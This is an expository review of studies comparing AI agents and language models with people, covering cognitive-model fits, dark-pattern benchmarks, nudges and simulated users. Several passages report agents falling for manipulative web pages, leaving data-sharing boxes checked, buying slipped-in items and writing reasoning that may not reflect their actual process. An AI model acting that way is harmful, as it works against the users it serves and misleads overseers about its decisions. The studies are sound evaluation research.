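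Da Pelo and colleagues suggest that a model and a brain may resemble each other simply because both received the same task. This can't fully explain why Centaur did better than Llama on the brain data, since both models read the same text. Another possible explanation is that Centaur's internal states contain better information than Llama's about what a person will choose next, and the person's brain activity also contains information about that choice. Centaur's internal states could therefore match brain activity more closely even if the model and the person arrive at the choice by different steps.

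In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) set out what researchers need to do before they use a foundation model (a large, pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks) to support a claim about cognition. Their framework has four stages, and each one exposes a gap in the evidence about Centaur.

Researchers must first convert the human experiment into a form the model can process without changing the problem. Orr and colleagues point out that Binz and colleagues never tested people on the text versions given to Centaur, and *CogBattery* has the same gap. Researchers must then state which model output corresponds to which human measure. Shah and colleagues warn that a close match under one such assumption may disappear under another. This seems to have happened with Centaur, whose predictions of the next choice matched people better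 than the choices it made when playing on its own.

The third stage compares the model with people, especially under conditions that distinguish between theories. In the horizon task, the difference between one free play and six matters more than the average reward. Finally, researchers compare models, or versions of a model with parts removed, to find which features the match depends on. Comparing Centaur with Llama shows that training on human choices improves the fit. It doesn't show which part of the network is responsible or whether people have anything like it.

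Shah and colleagues also give Centaur some credit because few models have covered as many experiments. A model that accounts for many related results is less likely to have matched them by luck than a model that accounts for only one. The researchers treat a close match as a reason to start looking for mechanisms.

### The same score by different steps

Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, who both worked on Centaur, later helped to compare how it and people work through tasks. Richardson and colleagues cite the resulting paper, *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, in their case for process audits. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each agent 50 times. Most of the tasks came from cognitive psychology, and some were the picture puzzles that websites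 use to keep out bots.

On 13 tasks, the agents' scores didn't differ significantly from people's. For each task, the researchers recorded process measures, such as how often a participant repeated a choice that had just been rewarded, how much information they gathered before deciding, and the order in which they clicked on pictures. They then trained a program to distinguish people from agents, using either the scores or the process measures.

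They report the program's success as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the program always rates the person as more human.

| Tasks | AUC from scores | AUC from process measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matching scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
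| 17 with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The 0.88 is clear evidence that people and agents can get the same score while behaving differently. The contrast with 0.55 is less impressive. Rmus and colleagues picked the 13 tasks because the scores were similar, so the scores were bound to be little help in telling people from agents. The program also had only one score for each task, but usually several process measures. Some of those measures are details of the error pattern, such as accuracy at the beginning, middle and end of a list, so part of the improvement comes from looking at errors in more detail rather than from observing steps.

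The agents also received still screenshots and sent back instructions that other software turned into clicks and key presses, while people watched the screen continuously and moved the mouse themselves. Some differences in behavior may therefore come from how the tasks were presented. In one task, participants turn over numbered tiles before judging which of two rows has the higher values. The instructions for people included a warning that they would lose points for every tile they turned over, but the agents' prompt, as printed by Rmus and colleagues, has no such warning. An agent that turned over more tiles than people did might have had no reason to stop.

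Centaur takes only text as input, so the researchers compared it with the agents on three tasks they could write out. For each process measure, they calculated how many standard deviations each model's average was from people's, then averaged these distances, so zero would be a perfect match.

| Model | Turning over tiles | Choosing from four card decks | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
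| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

Centaur was the closest to people on average, and the program classified 44% of its runs as human, compared with at most 8% for any of the three agents. Training on human choices therefore seems to have made it resemble people in more than its average score. Claude was closer to people on the card-sorting test, though, where Namazova and colleagues had also found Centaur unlike people. A small model with no training on human choices had an average distance of 0.86, closer than all three leading agents, but the program classified only about 7% of its runs as human. A model can therefore be close to people on average and still have an unusual combination of measures.

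Rmus and colleagues then trained other models to match people's process measures directly. This narrowed the gap on the training tasks, but the advantage largely disappeared on other tasks. The models had apparently learned to reproduce particular measures without learning to work as people do more generally. If a developer has trained a model to match process measures, that match is therefore open to the same doubt as a match in scores.

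Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that verifies that people online are human, so they have a commercial interest in finding differences that are hard to fake. The researchers tested people from a single recruitment site and don't claim to have measured human cognition in general.

Process measures also record only behaviour. A record of clicks shows more of what a participant did than a score does, but researchers must still infer the reason for each click. Someone might turn over only two tiles because she is impatient, because each tile loses her points, or because the first two numbers were far apart. An agent that also turned over two would match her on this measure whatever her reason. Deducting more points per tile could help to separate these explanations, since it should change her behaviour most if she stopped to save points.

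## Do people and agents fall for manipulative web pages for the same reasons?

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid subscription. Users' susceptibility is how often they fall for dark patterns.

*SusBench*, the study in which people and the best agent had almost equal totals, used a browser extension to insert 123 dark patterns of nine types, written by Guo and colleagues, into 55 websites. Each of the 313 tasks was an ordinary errand, such as putting a particular fleece jacket in the basket, with one of the patterns along the way. The 29 participants, whose median age was 25, each did 10 to 20 tasks. They thought they were in a general shopping experiment, and 25 of them said afterwards that the patterns came from the websites themselves.

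Five agents attempted the same tasks. Three ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Browser Use, open-source software that connects a language model to a browser. The other two were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ran in both Browser Use and Anthropic's own agent. The table shows the share of dark patterns that people and three of the agents avoided.

| Dark pattern | People | GPT-5 in Browser Use | Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use | Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's agent |
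|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted option styled as the main button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optional step that looks compulsory | 91.7% | 91.4% | 91.7% | 82.9% |
| Fake claim that other customers accept | 90.9% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 100% | 93.1% | 65.5% |
| Wording that shames the user for refusing | 85.3% | 93.9% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 69.0% | 46.7% | 83.9% |
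| Trick wording, such as a double negative | 46.7% | 42.9% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Preselected option | 44.1% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| *All types* | *67.5%* | *68.3%* | *66.0%* | *62.4%* |

The other two agents avoided 63.8% and 63.7%. People and the best agent, GPT-5 in Browser Use, did worst on the same three types: hidden information, preselected options and trick wording.

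This shared ranking suggests that some of the causes may be shared too. In one hidden-information task, for example, users learned about an extra fee only if they clicked on a line of text. Neither a person nor an agent had much reason to click, since the errand didn't require it. Showing the fee next to the price would probably help both, whatever their other differences.

Guo and colleagues proposed agents as stand-ins only for young, well-educated people who often shop online. Designers might use agents to catch manipulative pages before release, and regulators might use them to check many websites. Researchers could also test agents first when a design exploits psychological weaknesses and testing it on people may be unethical. But Guo and colleagues warned that agents do not have emotions or get tired, and that researchers should check results from agents against data from real people.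 Earlier studies had found that older and less educated shoppers are more susceptible to manipulative designs, and *SusBench* did not test whether agents could imitate these shoppers.

### How close is close enough?

Guo and colleagues tested whether avoidance depended on who was browsing and found no overall difference (p = 0.18). The null hypothesis in a test like this is that there is no difference, and a small study can easily miss a real one.

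An equivalence test makes the opposite assumption. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 percentage points. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large in either direction, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. The researcher can check this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and seeing whether all of it lies between −10 and 10 points.

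Guo and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test, but their percentages imply that people avoided 204 of 302 patterns and the GPT-5 agent avoided 196 of 287. The agent's rate is 0.7 points higher, with a 90% interval from about −5.6 to 7.1. This shows equivalence if differences of up to 10 points don't matter, but not if the limit is 5. For Anthropic's agent, the interval runs from about −11.6 to 1.3, which doesn't show equivalence even with a 10-point limit. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every attempt as independent although each person made at least ten.

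The totals also combine differences that partly cancel out. The GPT-5 agent did better than people on pop-ups and disguised advertisements and worse on preselected options and hidden information. A website with a different mix of dark patterns could therefore produce a clear gap between the agent and people.

The comparisons within each type are much less precise. People avoided 44.1% of preselected options (about 15 of 34), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided 13.3% (about 4 of 30). On its own, this gap would be statistically significant. But Guo and colleagues made 135 such comparisons, and some would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that requires much stronger evidence from each one. None of the 135 differences remained significant. With about 30 tasks on each side, a gap would have needed to reach roughly 40 percentage points to remain significant, so people and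 agents could still differ greatly.

Shared difficulty would also raise error consistency here, as it does on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. If a person and the GPT-5 agent had the avoidance rates in the table but succeeded and failed independently within each type, their error consistency would still be about 0.38. Only a higher value would suggest that something beyond the difficulty of each type makes them fail on the same pages.

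### One model, two views of the page

Claude Sonnet 4 had similar totals in its two agents, 66.0% and 62.4%, but its results differed by type of manipulation. In Browser Use, it avoided 93.1% of pop-ups and 46.7% of disguised advertisements. In Anthropic's agent, it avoided 65.5% of pop-ups and 83.9% of disguised advertisements. Since the model was the same, the software around it probably caused the difference.

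Guo and colleagues think the main cause is what each agent could see. Anthropic's agent received only screenshots, while Browser Use also read the page's code and drew a box around each element that the model could click. On the UPS website, a pop-up had a close button that was hard to see, but Browser Use found it in the code and drew a box around it. Of the 19 pop-ups that fooled anyone, 16 fooled only people, the agents that relied on screenshots, or both.

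The boxes seem to have made disguised advertisements harder to avoid. On the Starbucks website, a fake checkout button had the word "Advertisement" in small type above it. Browser Use drew its box around the button and left out the word, which may have led the model to mistake the button for the real one. A screenshot showed the button and the label together.

This explanation is plausible, though the two agents may also differ in their instructions and in how they carry out clicks. OpenAI's agent provides some support for the explanation, because it also relied on screenshots and had the same rates on pop-ups and disguised advertisements as Anthropic's agent, despite using a different model.

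A more direct test keeps the model the same and changes only its input. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) did this with an open model, GLM-4.5V. The model fell for 65.0% of dark patterns when it received screenshots with labelled elements, but 45.0% when it received only a text outline of the page. However, it also failed outright more often with the outline (26.7% of runs, compared with 11.7%), so some of its apparent resistance may come from breaking down before it reached the dark pattern.

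The input format also affects which remedies for agents would work for people. A bolder close button on a pop-up would probably help people and the agents that use screenshots, but would do little for Browser Use, which already finds the button in the code. People could see the small label on disguised advertisements, as Anthropic's agent could, yet they avoided only 60.0% of these patterns, possibly because they didn't read the label. In interviews, several participants described dismissing such things quickly or by reflex. A larger label might help people, but not an agent whose software cuts the label off.

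### Similar people, different agents

*DECEPTICON*, a larger test, had a very different result, with agents falling for dark patterns much more often than people did. It has 600 tasks on AI-generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. The 200 human participants fell for 31.0% of the dark patterns on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones, close to the 32.5% in *SusBench*. But the four agents that used the researchers' own simple software fell for 70.8% to 78.5% on the generated sites. Two agents with other software fell for 68.3% and 59.6%.

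Cuvin and colleagues also ran the generated tasks with the dark patterns removed. The agents then completed at least 98.7% of them and never took the unwanted action, so the patterns caused the failures. This is how often people and two of the agents fell for each type on the generated sites:

| Dark pattern | People | GPT-5 with simple software | OpenAI o3 in Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as adding items to the basket | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
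| Urgency, such as a countdown | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Misdirection, such as a trick question | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Social proof, such as "50 people are viewing this" | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| Obstruction, such as making prices hard to compare | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
| Forced action, such as needless registration | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| *All types* | *31.0%* | *70.8%* | *59.6%* |

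People and these agents fell for sneaking at the most similar rates. Sneaking works by escaping notice, as do hidden information and preselection in *SusBench*. Their rates differed most for social proof. All six agents in *DECEPTICON* fell for it at least 60% of the time, but the five in *SusBench* did so about 7% of the time.

The tasks probably explain much of this contrast. In *SusBench*, the instructions were usually specific, and a typical social-proof message claimed that 99% of customers had bought a protection plan, which was irrelevant to an agent looking for a particular jacket. Some tasks in *DECEPTICON* gave the agent more choice, such as those asking for "the best" air fryer. A claim that one product is popular then looks relevant, and an agent that believes it will buy that product. People given the same instructions mostly ignored such claims. This suggests that people and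 agents differ in how much they trust what a shop says, and that specific instructions would hide this difference.

Much the same agents also fell for dark patterns more often when the tasks changed. Cuvin and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents, with the models that *SusBench* had used, on 60 of their tasks. OpenAI's agent fell for the dark pattern in 41.7% of runs and Anthropic's in 46.6%, compared with 36.3% and 37.6% in *SusBench*. The real increase may be larger, because these figures include the 38.3% and 27.6% of runs that failed outright, whereas *SusBench* excluded runs in which the agent never responded to the pattern. If no failed run triggered a dark pattern, the rates in the remaining runs were about 68% and 64%.

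People's overall rate hardly changed between the generated and the real sites in *DECEPTICON*, but that stability is partly a coincidence too. Their rate for sneaking dropped from 54.5% to 31.2%, while their rates for misdirection and forced action rose by about 12 points each.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. The largest of four versions of Qwen2.5-VL fell for 73.7% of them, and the smallest for about 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from about 38% to 71.2% when it could reason at much greater length. But the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so it may often have failed before it reached the dark pattern, which could explain part of the trend.

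In one case, though, the extra reasoning seems to have been the problem. While Gemini was looking for the best air fryer, a pop-up warned that Air Fryer B would soon be gone. With little reasoning, the model dismissed this as "classic marketing" and chose a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later wrote that the message might point to a worthwhile product, and chose B.

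### Habit and the drive to finish

Only one of these research teams set out to explain why people and agents fail. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested six agents and 22 people. About ten to twelve people faced each pattern on their own. Both groups did badly on preselected options, trick questions, hidden information and requests for unnecessary personal data.

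Tang and colleagues attribute the human failures to habit and mental shortcuts. Five participants said they scan a page for anything that stands out, and so missed details that were hard to notice. Others registered for an account because websites often require one. The researchers attribute the agents' failures to blind spots in their procedures and a drive to finish the task. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned a checked box that shared the user's information, but left it checked. One wrote that there was no need to interact with the box because it was already checked.

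The clearest contrast came from a shop that slipped an extra item into the basket. Seven in ten people noticed and corrected the order. All four agents that used Browser Use bought the extra item, even though one had mentioned the duplicate. Tang and colleagues argue that agents lack the human ability to correct course when something goes wrong. But OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's agent didn't buy the extra item, so not all agents have this weakness. Those two also paused to ask the user what to do on several other tasks, which Tang and colleagues attribute to safety rules the developers had added.

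These explanations rest mainly on what agents wrote about their decisions and on interviews in which people watched recordings of their sessions and explained their choices. As Pylyshyn warned, such reports can leave out real steps and include invented ones. "It was a habit" is also an easy answer for people who have just learned that they missed something.

An agent's written reasoning has similar problems. The model generates it much as it generates its other answers, and it need not describe the process that led to the click. Four of the agents wrote their reasons just before each action, but Operator gave its reasons only after the task, when the researchers asked. An agent may have responded to a manipulative design that it never mentions, or may not have used the information when it does mention one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge these limits for both people and agents.

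The two explanations also overlap, so their different wording doesn't establish that the causes differ. A person who accepts a ticked box "out of habit" may be trying to finish quickly, and an agent that sees "no need to interact" with the box has left a default alone, as people habitually do.

Changing the supposed cause of the error would be more informative. If agents leave a box ticked because unticking it takes an extra step, they should do much better when neither option starts out selected and they have to choose. If they leave it ticked because their goal is too narrow, adding "share no data unless the shop needs it" to the instructions should help. Researchers could make the same changes for people and see whether the improvements match.

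*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses paired tasks of this kind. Both tasks in a pair have the same steps, available actions and scoring, but one page has an honest chart and the other a misleading one. If the agent consistently acts differently on the two pages, the chart caused the difference.

Cuvin and colleagues tested whether ignorance of dark patterns was one cause of the agents' failures. A general warning about dark patterns reduced the rate at which four agents fell for them by an average of 12 percentage points. Telling the agents which type was present and how to avoid it reduced the rate by about 29 points, but they still fell for 39% to 50% of the patterns. Ignorance therefore explains some failures, but in others the agents wrote that a design was deceptive and went along with it anyway. The human participants received no warnings, so it is unclear whether the same help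 would have benefited people more than agents.

### Nudges and the size of the reaction

A nudge makes one option more likely to be chosen by changing how the options appear, without removing the others. It needn't be deceptive. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested language models on a game that earlier researchers had given to people. The player sees a grid of baskets that contain hidden numbers of prizes. Players lose points for each number they uncover, so they have to decide how many to uncover before choosing a basket.

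In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), the 14 models usually reacted much more strongly to nudges than people did. People accepted a default basket about 88% of the time, while several models did so 99% to 100% of the time. When the game made unhelpful information cheaper to uncover, people used it 57% of the time and most models 83% to 100%. But people accepted a suggestion that came late in the game 25% of the time, while some models did so only 7% to 13% of the time.

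Agents that react strongly to a nudge can still score about the same as people. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), people averaged 174.9 points when the game offered a default. Four models each averaged exactly 179.5, which was not significantly different from the human score. The models would all get the same average if they accepted the default every time. The default was usually a good basket, so accepting it without checking scored about as well as people's mixture of accepting and checking. If the default were misleading, always accepting it would score worse than sometimes checking.

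Preselected options in *SusBench* are also defaults, and the difference is in the same direction. All five agents avoided them less often than people did, averaging about 25% compared with 44.1%. This result calls for caution because it was picked out after seeing the data, but the game gives an independent reason to take it seriously.

The same research group, Cherep, Ma and colleagues, also ran experiments in an online shop for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). They had 17 models choose between two similar products, such as two in the same category at similar prices. They sometimes added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" below one product's title. Thirty people chose between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a person or model would choose a product.

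| Feature | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher customer rating | 5.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 15.2 |
| Nudge | 9.9 | 37.2 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Nudge, with equal ratings and prices | Not tested | 55.9 | 53.3 | 48.4 |

The models reacted far more strongly than people to ratings. But when the products' ratings and prices could differ, nudges affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people. When the researchers made ratings and prices equal, nudges had a large effect on most models. Models such as o3 therefore seem to follow the rating when ratings differ and the nudge when nothing else separates the products. People never saw the equal pairs, so it is unclear whether they would also have relied more on the nudge.

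Cherep and colleagues argue that agents are biased in the same direction as people but lack the limits on attention and effort that usually explain human biases. They suggest that the agents' biases come from the models' training data and rewards. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by varying the training. They did vary the description of the customer. When they told a model that the customer didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When they said that the customer valued experts highly, the model followed the recommendation nearly every time. A model's susceptibility to a nudge therefore depends on its instructions, and a single sentence in them could create or remove a match with human behavior.

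A seller could also influence agents and people separately. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh) defines a "mecha-nudge" as a subtle change that sways AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people, and looks for such changes in more than six million Etsy listings. A regulator who tested a listing on agents might therefore find a problem that barely affects human shoppers.

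### Newer agents

The match in *SusBench* applies to models from 2025 and earlier. The 2026 version of the basket game included some newer models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Models that reasoned at length sometimes came close to human sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used much more computation. This seems to conflict with *DECEPTICON*, in which longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more susceptible. The difference may be because a player can check a suggested basket by uncovering its contents, whereas an agent on a shopping page often cannot check whether an item is about to sell out. More reasoning may help when the model can check a claim, but otherwise lead it to generate more reasons to accept the claim.

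Developers also have a reason to make agents less susceptible than people. *Don't Click That* (2026) is about teaching web agents to resist deceptive interfaces, and *CAVEAT* (2026) is about making them more robust on websites whose owners' interests conflict with the user's. If such training works, agents will avoid more dark patterns while people keep missing the same ticked boxes. An agent that once matched people's error rate will then start to pass pages that still mislead people.

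## Is it safe to test on AI agents in place of people?

Testing on people takes time and money. For their study of medical chatbots, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) spent nearly eight weeks collecting data from 1,298 people. They paid each person £2.25, about £2,900 in all, and had to replace 98 people because the chatbots stopped responding. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models as simulated users, and one set of their analyses took about seven minutes on a graphics processor.

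Agents also make it easier to repeat a test. A person who has found a hidden fee once will look for it next time, but an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last can be shown the same page a hundred times with one word changed. Some tests can also harm the people who take part. A phishing test sends people deceptive emails to see who gives away a password, and a persuasion experiment tries to change what they believe. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes one team's suggestion that simulated people could serve as "crash dummies" for security and privacy experiments.

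Engineers design crash dummies to bend where human bodies bend. If a dummy broke as often as people do, but in different places, they would put the padding in the wrong part of the car.

### A remedy that works on agents

In a hypothetical example of the same mistake, a hundred people and a hundred agents sign up for a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, and 40 of each fail to notice. Most of the people who fail never read the terms, while most of the agents that fail read them but misunderstand them.

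| Hypothetical failures per 100 | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| From not reading the terms | 32 | 8 |
| From misunderstanding them | 8 | 32 |
| *Total on the original page* | *40* | *40* |
| *Total with clearer wording* | *32* | *8* |
| *Total with a pause for reading* | *8* | *32* |

Suppose a regulator tests clearer wording on AI agents alone. The new wording prevents every misunderstanding but doesn't help anyone who skips the terms. The agents' failures fall from 40 to 8, so she makes the wording compulsory. People's failures then fall only from 40 to 32, because most of them came from skipping the terms.

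Testing on agents could also mislead her about which of two remedies is better. Suppose the alternative is a pause that gets everyone to read the terms, and that those who had skipped them can understand them. The pause would reduce people's failures to 8 and agents' to 32. A test on agents would therefore rank the two remedies in the wrong order, and she could not tell this from the matching 40% failure rates on the original page.

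### Customers who make it easy

Something similar happens in customer service. Developers often test customer-service agents on τ-bench, a set of tasks such as returning a customer's order or changing a flight. A second language model usually plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, and compared the results with those of a simulated customer. GPT-4o ran both the simulated customer and the agent.

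The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones, and judged who was at fault in each. With real customers, the customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone in 24.5%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who relied on the simulation would expect that fixing the agent's mistakes could prevent about half of the failures, but with real customers it would prevent only about a quarter. The samples are small and the fault ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, but the results show how the hypothetical regulator's problem could arise in practice.

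This was barely visible in the overall success rates. Seshadri and colleagues picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, at which the agent succeeded with the simulated customer in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of runs. Its average with simulated customers was therefore 50%, and its average with American speakers of Standard American English was 50.6%. But within each level, the two success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points on average.

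With all the American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer. Part of the gap between the simulated and human results comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If the agent fails a task five times out of five, it will probably do a little better on the next five runs, even with the same simulated customer.

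The simulation also represented some groups better than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Average gap from simulated customers, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

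Success rates showed no statistically significant difference between countries, but across all ages they differed significantly between speakers of the two American dialects. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rate was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 members. A company that checked its simulation against the first group would find a close match in the totals but overestimate how well its agent serves the second.

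*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated customers on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers, creating what the paper calls an "easy mode" for the agent, and with some of them its success rate reached 77.8%. These simulated customers gave their details all at once and stayed polite when the agent made a mistake. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and brief in 1.0%, compared with 29.0% for people.

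GPT-4o nevertheless affected the agent's success much as people did. When the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people in communication style, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. A developer would therefore learn little from GPT-4o about how an agent copes with curt or angry customers.

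The measure of success is also a stand-in, because τ-bench automatically checks whether the final order or booking is correct. Participants thought that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check had succeeded. Simulated customers were not a good substitute for participants' opinions either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

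Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a customer played by GPT-5-mini to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of the customer's habits became more human-like, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent's success rates with this customer also moved further from its success rates with people. This was a small trial on 50 tasks, so other instructions may work better.

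### Patients who all do the same thing

Bean and colleagues gave each participant descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Most participants discussed each problem with one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Everyone then chose a kind of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might be responsible. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing a patient who has no medical knowledge.

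| | Chatbot alone | Chatbot with simulated patients | Chatbot with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | less than 44.2% |

A developer using the simulation would have learned that conversations lose information about possible conditions, but would have underestimated the loss. The developer would have seen no sign of a problem with the choice of care. The researchers read 30 of the human conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information. People also ignored some of the chatbots' correct suggestions.

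The simulated patients were a weak guide to which medical problems would cause people the most trouble. When they did 10 points better at choosing care for one problem than for another, people did only about two or three points better. Their results for naming conditions had no relationship to people's. The simulated patients also varied little, so running GPT-4o ten times was more like testing one patient ten times than testing ten patients. In 26 of the 30 combinations of problem and chatbot, all ten made the right choice of care or all ten made the wrong one.

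The chatbots date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues tried only one model and one set of instructions for the simulated patients. Other simulations may do better. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reports that its simulated patient behaved more like human role-players than earlier ones did. But according to *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026), simulated patients still tend to be polite, orderly and medically coherent, which real patients often aren't.

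### Too careful, or not trusting enough

Li and colleagues tested whether 12 models could reproduce 30 findings about security and privacy from 15 earlier studies of people. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

These averages are hard to interpret. For the 11 tests of behaviour, the formula compares how often simulated people do something in two conditions and gives a higher score to a larger ratio, regardless of the human ratio. If 70% of simulated people disclose a secret on a casual web page and 50% on a formal one, the score is only 54, even if real people did exactly the same. Scores below 50 are more informative because they mean the simulation reversed the human effect.

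One finding that some of the simulations reversed is the "control paradox". In the original experiment, people revealed more sensitive information when they could decide which of their answers the researchers would publish. In those simulations, the simulated participants revealed less when they had this control. A company that tested a new privacy setting this way might conclude that it makes users more guarded, when it would lead them to share more.

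The simulated people were often too careful. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 chose the highest answer on a five-point scale with one style of character description. With another style, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

The descriptions could also create or remove an effect. In one test, people were more willing to give real details to a website that linked to its privacy policy. Simulated people with a general description of their attitudes to privacy gave false details almost every time, with or without the link. When the description was specific to the situation, all 100 gave false details without the link, but only 21 did with it. A researcher who didn't already know the human result couldn't tell which description to trust.

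Wang and Hu studied a different decision, whether to rely on an AI system's answer. They used results from an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. People relied on the most confident answers 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. Mistral Small, the closest match to people among the four models in the main comparison, did so 33% to 53% of the time. Across all subjects and confidence levels, its rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

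A researcher may care less about these rates than about differences between subject areas, such as whether people trust an AI system more on mathematics than on law. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average. A researcher would have done better to skip the simulation and assume no differences, which would have been off by 4.6 points. Repeating the experiment with new people would have been off by roughly 3.5 points.

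The models got one ranking mostly right by relying more on answers that sounded more certain, but most people could have predicted that without an experiment. Wang and Hu tested only open models, none of them leading ones, and had no records of individual people's choices, so their results don't rule out better stand-ins for people on this task.

### Persuasion and phishing

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They had eight models play the poster and judge each reply.

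The pairing fixes the human rate at 50%. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, matched it almost exactly, at 50.1%. But it wrongly rejected 21.7% of replies and wrongly accepted 21.8%, so its errors cancelled out in the total. It agreed with the posters on 56.5% of replies, when chance alone would give 50%. That is a κ of 0.13, and all eight models had κ values between 0.08 and 0.18.

Low agreement with the posters doesn't prove much by itself, because a reply that persuades one person may not persuade another, and Chen and colleagues had only one poster's verdict on each reply. However, the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters. They also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to change their minds when a reply added something new. A campaigner who used these models to choose between drafts might pick the less persuasive one.

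*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI persuaders by having them talk to simulated people. One persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false, which Moore and colleagues didn't regard as persuasion. When an ordinary language model played the listener, it changed its stated beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation, repetition moved its belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 0.01.

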